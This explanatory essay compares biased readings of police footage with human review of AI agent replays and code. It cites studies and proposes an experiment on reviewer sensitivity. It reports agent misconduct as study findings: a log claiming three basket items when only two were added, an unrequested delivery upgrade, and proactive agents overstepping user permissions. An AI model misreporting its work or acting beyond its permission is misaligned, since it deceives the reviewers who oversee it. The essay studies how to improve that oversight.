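Five examiners is a small sample, but each judged the same prints twice, so differences between examiners can't explain the changes. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, gave 17 analysts a DNA mixture from a real rape case without telling them about the case. The original analysts, who knew about the case, had said they could not exclude a particular suspect. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four called the evidence inconclusive. This was not a randomised comparison, so the original analysts may also have differed from the 17 in other ways.

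Sequential unmasking is designed to prevent such effects. An examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features. She then sees the suspect's print and any other information she needs, one item at a time. In the version that Dror, Thompson and colleagues proposed in 2015, she may revise her first description, but only within limits, and the change is recorded in the file.

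The closest video test of sequential unmasking is the hotel-arrest experiment, in which Jones and colleagues found that watching the footage first did not protect people from the officer's misleading report. However, participants wrote down what they had seen only after reading the report and finishing another task. Sequential unmasking would have them do this before reading the report, so the experiment did not test the full procedure.

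Police forces face a related choice about whether officers should watch footage before writing a statement. Scientific American describes a 2016 paper in which the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues argued that officers should write first, because watching the video might strengthen their memory of what it shows but weaken their recall of anything outside the frame. *Law and (rec)order* reports that only a minority of forces prohibit officers from watching first. The rule would not be popular with the public either, since 81% of participants in the second imagined-crime experiment said they would want to see the footage before writing their own statement.

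Withholding relevant information can make judgments less accurate. Suppose a reviewer starts undecided about the stadium clip, which is twice as likely if the steward tripped as if he shoved the man. After watching, she should be 67% sure that he tripped. Now suppose the steward lost his last job for hitting a customer, and such a record is three times as common among stewards who shove people as among those who trip. She should then be only 40% sure that he tripped. If the reviewers never learn about the record, they may agree with one another but be further from the best estimate.

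Some judgments require context. For example, whether an officer used reasonable force may depend on a radio report that a man was armed. Sequential unmasking avoids much of this problem because it delays information rather than removing it. A reviewer can first record whether the man's hand went to his pocket, then learn about the radio report and decide whether the officer's fear was reasonable.

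Viewers never need to know information that is irrelevant to the question. Jurors in *They Saw a Protest* could say whether anyone stood in a doorway without knowing the protesters' cause, although a real trial could seldom hide the cause from them. But hiding information does not change the attitudes viewers already hold. Ruth will distrust the steward as soon as she sees his yellow vest, unless someone disguises it.

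### Discussing the footage before a verdict

In Lassiter and colleagues' second experiment, 42 adults discussed Page's trial for an average of 25 minutes before giving individual verdicts. The conviction rate was still about 35 percentage points lower when the camera had faced the interrogator than when it had shown both men. Discussion therefore did not remove the effect of the camera angle, but the experiment had no group that skipped the discussion, so it cannot show whether talking reduced the effect.

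Jurors who have all watched the same version of a confession share the bias it creates, and none of them can correct it by describing another angle. But prior attitudes differ within a mixed jury, so Tomas could tell Ruth about the kerb, and she could ask to see the clip again and look for it.

In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Samuel Sommers (2006; not the Sommers of the police-clip surveys) compared how all-white and racially mixed mock juries considered the trial of a Black defendant. The mixed groups exchanged a wider range of information, and white jurors in them cited more facts and made fewer errors than white jurors in all-white groups. They were also more lenient before discussion began, so some of the benefit came from expecting to talk to people unlike themselves. The study is good evidence that mixed juries discuss a case more thoroughly, but it did not measure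 whether people with opposing attitudes came to agree about what a recording showed.

Discussion among like-minded people may strengthen the influence of prior attitudes. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie assembled about 60 people from a liberal and a conservative city in Colorado and had them discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. The participants discussed policy rather than a video, but a panel of people who all distrust the police could plausibly become more certain about a police video in the same way.

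Kahan and colleagues expect jurors from different backgrounds to reach agreement most easily when one side holds its initial opinion less strongly. Video may make that less likely, since watching the clip of Donel Stogner's death made people who identified strongly with the police more certain of their verdict.

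## Whether trust in an AI agent changes how its replays are read

People who check an AI agent's work are often in much the same position as jurors watching a police video. Agents that operate a computer usually record each step. An agent replay is such a record, either a screen recording or a step-by-step log, that a person reviews afterwards.

Suppose the office at Ruth and Tomas's stadium asks an agent to order forty stewards' vests from its usual supplier for under £300. In the replay, the agent finds the vests, opens an old invoice, returns to the shop, chooses next-day delivery and pays £291. Ruth, who once had an agent book her the wrong flight, thinks this one opened the invoice by mistake and then wasted money on delivery. Tomas, who uses an agent every day, thinks it opened the invoice to check which sizes the office bought last time.

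### What a replay contains and what a reviewer must judge

A reviewer has to work out what the agent did, whether it had permission, and whether an odd step was an error. The number of vests on the order is a matter of fact. Whether it had permission is less clear, because nobody mentioned delivery and the total stayed under £300. The detour to the invoice looks the same on screen whether it was a sensible check or a mistake.

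Replays differ in how much they show a reviewer. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes recordings prepared for an AI judge that looks for harm in other agents' runs. Each numbered step includes the text on the agent's screen, the reasoning it generated and the code it ran, and a screenshot shows the final state. In one version of the test, the judge gets neither the reasoning nor the code and has to rely on what was on each screen and what changed. Replays for human reviewers can also include or omit the reasoning and code. An agent's reasoning might explain the detour to the invoice, but it is the agent's own account, so reading it is a little like reading the officer's report alongside the body camera footage.

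In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the runs of Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web. Users see a text log of the agent's plan and actions, and can click an icon beside an action to open the matching screenshot. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used the system for three set tasks. Person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the agent had added only two.

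After trying several other displays, the researchers built one that spells out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but were hardly more accurate, though such a small experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process.

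### People rating an agent's logs

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people who trust an AI agent and people who distrust it review the same replay. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared displays, not reviewers with different attitudes.

The closest study of agent logs looks at the reverse effect, how what people read affects their trust. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) built Proactivity-Gym, a simulated setting for testing agents that start useful work before anyone asks. They also had 30 people rate logs covering about a week of such an agent's interactions with a user. An agent can quietly prepare something, suggest it for approval, or go ahead and do it, and users differ in how far they want it to go. A programmer might let an agent edit test code freely but insist on approving changes to the application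 itself.

When the agent overstepped once, participants' trust fell sharply, even though the work was correct. Their trust did not necessarily recover when the agent respected the user's wishes again. Overstepping had much less effect on the trust scores given by AI models serving as judges, which mostly followed how well the agent had done the work.

The study shows that people treat whether an agent had permission to act as separate from whether it acted correctly, and that reading a single log can lower their opinion of the agent. They would bring that opinion to the next replay. The study doesn't show whether they would find more errors or only suspect more.

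People who use an agent directly react in a similar way. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The students regretted letting it act without showing them its plans first, even when they rated the result a success. They trusted it least when it emailed a professor (3.10 out of 5), and that was also when they most wanted to approve its actions (4.65). They let it act much more freely when it was finding a file or planning a timetable. Someone who is relaxed about the invoice in the vest replay may therefore be strict about the payment, and a single question about trust in AI would not be enough to show this.

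### The same work with a "human" or an "AI" label

A provenance label is a statement of who or what produced a piece of work. Experiments with these labels resemble same-footage studies because participants can judge identical work but are randomly assigned different labels. Most of these experiments use computer code, which developers routinely review before adding it to a shared project.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. Humans had written all the code before tools like ChatGPT appeared. In two of the files, a header attributed one or two passages to an invented AI tool and gave the prompt supposedly used to produce them. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it had the header, up to 60% longer for complex code. But their eyes moved across it in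 jumps of the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that they read no more thoroughly. Some of the extra time may have gone on comparing the code with the prompt. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompts, which unlabelled passages did not have.

Twelve participants said they had looked for different things in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A game developer explained that strangely complex code seems to have a reason behind it if a human wrote it, but just looks strange if an AI did. Ruth and Tomas could disagree about the invoice in the same way.

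This study comes closest to showing that trust changes how reviewers read the same work. However, the researchers learned about trust from interviews after the review, so they could not rule out that other differences between participants produced the pattern. They also planted faults in every file but chose not to score who found them, so it is unknown whether the trusting or the distrustful reviewers did better.

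*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) measured whether reviewers made correct decisions. Each of 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to the code. The study randomly varied whether the revision carried a human or an AI label and whether the code was simple or complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on how often people accepted wrong revisions or rejected correct ones. Reviewers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

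This is the strongest evidence that a bare label changes little, but it does not rule out a small effect. About 190 people saw each label, so the margin of error on the difference between two acceptance rates is roughly 10 points, and the study could easily have missed an effect of five points. The complexity result also has two possible explanations. Reviewers of complex code had become worse at telling good revisions from bad if they rejected correct revisions as often as before, but if they rejected fewer, they may only have become more willing to accept any revision.

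Earlier label experiments gave mixed results too. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Huang and colleagues showed 37 students code changes attributed to a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the changes attributed to the machine slightly less often, but the machine was a repair tool that predated language models. In 2024 Tang and colleagues had 28 participants check and repair AI-generated code. Those who knew its source put in more effort and did better in some respects. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Tang's participants could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help, so many reviewers may not know whose work they are judging unless told.

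*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In the study, 505 Americans rated the logic of comments on news stories. Each participant read 32 comments, half of which contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice is right because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same label on all 32 comments or no labels. The table shows how logical people found the fallacious comments, on a scale from 1 to 5.

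| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Ratings of the sound comments were similar under every label and averaged 3.84. If a human label had only made readers more generous, it should have raised those ratings too, and there was room for them to rise. Instead, readers who saw the human label rated good and bad arguments about half a point apart, while readers who saw an AI label or no label rated them about 1.3 or 1.4 points apart. This looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a change of criterion, although Nahar and colleagues did not calculate either measure.

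Readers who saw either of the two most trusted labels also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less carefully. People were no more critical with the AI label than with no label, which suggests that the human label made them less critical.

A replay reviewer who trusts an agent might relax in the same way, but the experiment does not show this because its trusted author was a person. Singh and colleagues may have found no comparable effect because developers reviewing code have more information than the author's name. They also asked each developer about only one revision, while Nahar and colleagues collected 32 judgments from each reader, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

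### Why reviewers report more caution than experiments find

When asked directly, most developers say they treat AI-authored code differently. In an October 2026 paper, Rahman and colleagues report a survey that asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from humans and from AI. Initially, 64.9% of respondents trusted the AI-authored ones less, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored ones more.

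| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the outset | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve despite a remaining doubt, and document it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block approval until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

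If the participants in Singh and colleagues' experiment had behaved like this, they would probably have rejected more AI-labelled revisions, both correct and incorrect. Singh and colleagues found no such shift in criterion.

Both results can be right because they concern different things. The survey respondents were thinking about the AI-authored changes they meet at work, and many complained that these are large or ignore how the project works. Often nobody can explain them, and the share of respondents who would stop a review because it was unclear who was responsible for the code rose from 14.6% to 29.3%. An experiment that puts an AI label on a small, self-contained revision removes these problems. A reviewer could truthfully report blocking AI-authored changes more often and still ignore the label in the experiment.

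Records of real reviews have the same limitation as the survey. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a companion paper by Rahman and colleagues, cites an analysis which found that people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code. But the AI-generated code was different code, and it may have needed more work.

People also describe their own reviewing inaccurately. Many of Khojah and colleagues' participants said they read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they spent longer on it. Others said the label made no difference to them but still tended to glance at the labelled passages.

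The order of the survey questions may have widened the gap further. Someone who answers a question about human authors and then the same question about AI can see what the researchers are comparing, and may feel that a careful professional ought to answer differently. For this reason, Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps they found as upper bounds in the companion paper.

A participant who accepts a faulty revision in an experiment faces no consequences, but a developer who approves one at work may have to explain it to colleagues. These higher stakes could make real reviewers more cautious with AI-authored code than the experiment suggests, though less cautious than they report being.

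Asking reviewers for their reasons also doesn't establish whether trust in an AI affected their judgment. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), reviewers who were given an AI's recommendation mostly explained their decisions by how readable or correct the code was. Reasons involving the AI made up 3.42% of the answers. These explanations may be accurate, but people who don't notice that they are relying on a source will not give it as a reason.

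### Approval as a habit

Reviewers may also approve an agent's work out of routine, whatever they think of the agent. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Developers reported that AI tools had increased the number and size of the changes waiting for review, and that the resulting fatigue could lead them to review superficially or not at all. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also mentions a trend towards rubber-stamping in its review of earlier research, and warns that studies of how AI affects review often reach opposite conclusions from largely the same data.

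*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted a larger share of past suggestions were also more likely to accept later ones. This could be habit, or some developers may work on problems for which the tool gives better suggestions.

The format of a replay can also encourage approval. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw an agent on websites designed to manipulate users. Letting the playback run counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement, so a participant who was not paying attention would have approved everything. In signal detection terms, this format and a long queue both raise the criterion for reporting an error. Researchers who looked only at approval rates could mistake the result for trust.

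### What carries over from police footage

The hotel arrest in Georgia is probably the best guide to how people read replays. The officer's false report misled even people who had watched the footage, and an agent's log is also a written account by the party under review, usually shown beside the screenshots. The participant who believed that three items were in the pizza basket made the same kind of mistake as the people misled by the report.

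Attention probably matters at least as much with agent replays as with police video. A police clip may last 45 seconds, but participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study found the agent's log and screenshots long and repetitive. Few reviewers will read every step, so most must choose which steps to open. Khojah and colleagues' interviews suggest that trust affects what they look for in those steps.

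In the police studies, attitudes usually affected verdicts more than answers about plain facts. If the same is true of replays, Ruth and Tomas will agree about the number of vests and argue about whether the agent should have paid for next-day delivery.

Reviewers of an agent's replay can often check the outcome, for example by counting the vests when they arrive at the office, whereas viewers of police footage cannot look up what Renee Good intended. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for agents, records a digital fingerprint of the system's state before and after every step. Software then replays the run, confirms that the fingerprints match and applies fixed rules to decide whether the agent broke a policy. People review only the cases that remain unclear, but they receive the results of the automatic checks together with the evidence. Research on hiding context from forensic examiners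 suggests that they should record their own reading before seeing those results.

Checks like these can establish what the agent did more easily than whether it had permission. For example, a fingerprint of the system can't show whether the instruction "order vests for under £300" allows the agent to choose faster delivery.

An agent's track record is also better evidence than most of what viewers know about a police officer. The same version of an agent may have done hundreds of similar tasks, and somebody may have checked the results. Under Bayes' rule, a reviewer who knows that 90% of those runs were sound should read an odd step more charitably than one who knows that 60% were. Tomas therefore has good reason to think well of the agent if he knows it has a good record, but not if he is just enthusiastic about AI in general.

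An agent's track record has to come from independent checks to justify trust in the agent. A record based only on replays that earlier reviewers approved partly measures how much those reviewers trusted the agent, so using it to justify more trust counts their opinion twice. The record may also be a poor guide to a new version or an unfamiliar task.

Trust in AI may be less tied to identity than attitudes to the police are. Identity-protective cognition requires a group with a shared belief. Rahman and colleagues found that lower trust in AI-authored code was spread fairly evenly among their respondents, and the typical gap was one point on the trust scale whatever their experience. The students who used OpenClaw changed their minds from one task to the next, which people seldom do with beliefs that mark them as members of a group. But neither study asked about politics or cultural worldviews,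 and developers who see AI as a threat to their profession could come to treat distrust of it as a sign of loyalty.

Suspicion about motives may matter less as well. In five studies reported in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) found that people rated an AI more favourably than a human when its only role was to uphold rules set by others, because they thought the AI had no ulterior motives. Much of the disagreement about police videos is about motives, such as whether an officer was frightened or angry. Reviewers who assume that an agent has no motives have less to disagree about, and will probably attribute an odd step to a malfunction. This may not hold for agents that shop or send email, because they have much more discretion than a system that only applies rules.

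### An experiment on trust and replays

Researchers could test directly whether trust changes how people read replays. They would record one agent doing forty ordinary office tasks, then make a second version of each recording with a planted error. The errors should vary and could include a wrong date, a log entry for something that never happened, or a purchase that nobody authorised. Each reviewer would watch all forty tasks, with an error in a randomly chosen twenty. Every replay should also include a harmless odd step, like the detour to the invoice, so that reviewers cannot treat oddness as a sign of error.

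The researchers would also randomly assign what reviewers learn about the agent beforehand. One group would read that independent checks had found errors in 10% of its past runs, a second would read that the checks had found errors in 40%, and a third would get no record. Both figures could be true if the 10% came from easy tasks and the 40% from hard ones. The group without a record would provide the neutral comparison that *They Saw a Protest* lacked.

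After each replay, reviewers would answer a factual question, such as how many vests the agent ordered, then say whether it had permission for everything it did and whether the run contained an error. They would get no feedback, because it would soon show them how reliable the agent was. Software would record which steps they opened and for how long. The formulas from the stadium gate example would convert the answers about errors into each reviewer's sensitivity and criterion.

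A difference in criterion would not be enough to show bias. Someone who expects few errors should demand more evidence before reporting one. If missing an error is as bad as raising a false alarm, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′,

where p is the share of runs that the reviewer expects to contain an error and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose Tomas reads the good record and Ruth the bad one, and both have a sensitivity of 1.5.

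| Reviewer | Runs expected to contain an error | Best criterion (c) | Errors caught | Sound runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 10% | +1.46 | 24% | 1% |
| Ruth | 40% | +0.27 | 68% | 15% |

Tomas would miss three-quarters of the errors and Ruth about a third, although they are equally good at spotting errors and both use the record correctly.

To remove this legitimate reason for disagreeing, the researchers could tell half the reviewers in each group that exactly half of the replays contain an error. These reviewers would then have no reason to expect more or fewer errors because of the track record. In both groups, they should place their cut-off at the midpoint (c = 0), which would catch 77% of the errors and wrongly flag 23% of the sound runs. If those who had read the good record still reported fewer errors than those who had read the bad one, they would be giving the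 agent credit that the evidence did not support.

Lower sensitivity among reviewers shown the agent's good record would be more worrying, because it would mean trust had made them worse at telling sound runs from faulty ones, as the human label seems to have done for Nahar and colleagues' readers. The log of opened steps would help explain why. If the trusting reviewers had skipped the steps that contained the errors, the cause would be attention, and a tool that made them open those steps might help. If they had opened the same steps as the other reviewers, they must have interpreted or remembered them differently.

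With 100 reviewers in each of the six groups, the margin of error on a difference in average sensitivity would be a little under 0.2, assuming reviewers' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of about 0.5. The researchers could also ask all reviewers about their trust in AI several weeks before the study, as Kahan and colleagues did with cultural worldviews. They could then test whether long-held attitudes have the same effect as a record a reviewer has just read, though the evidence on attitudes would only be correlational.

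Half the replays in this design contain an error, which is far more than someone reviewing a good agent would see at work. People who almost never find anything wrong may stop looking, and trust built up over months of sound runs may affect them more than a sentence about past performance. A more realistic version would plant an error in one run out of twenty. But each reviewer would need to watch 400 replays to see twenty errors, so the researchers would probably have to run it inside a company where people already review agents every day.
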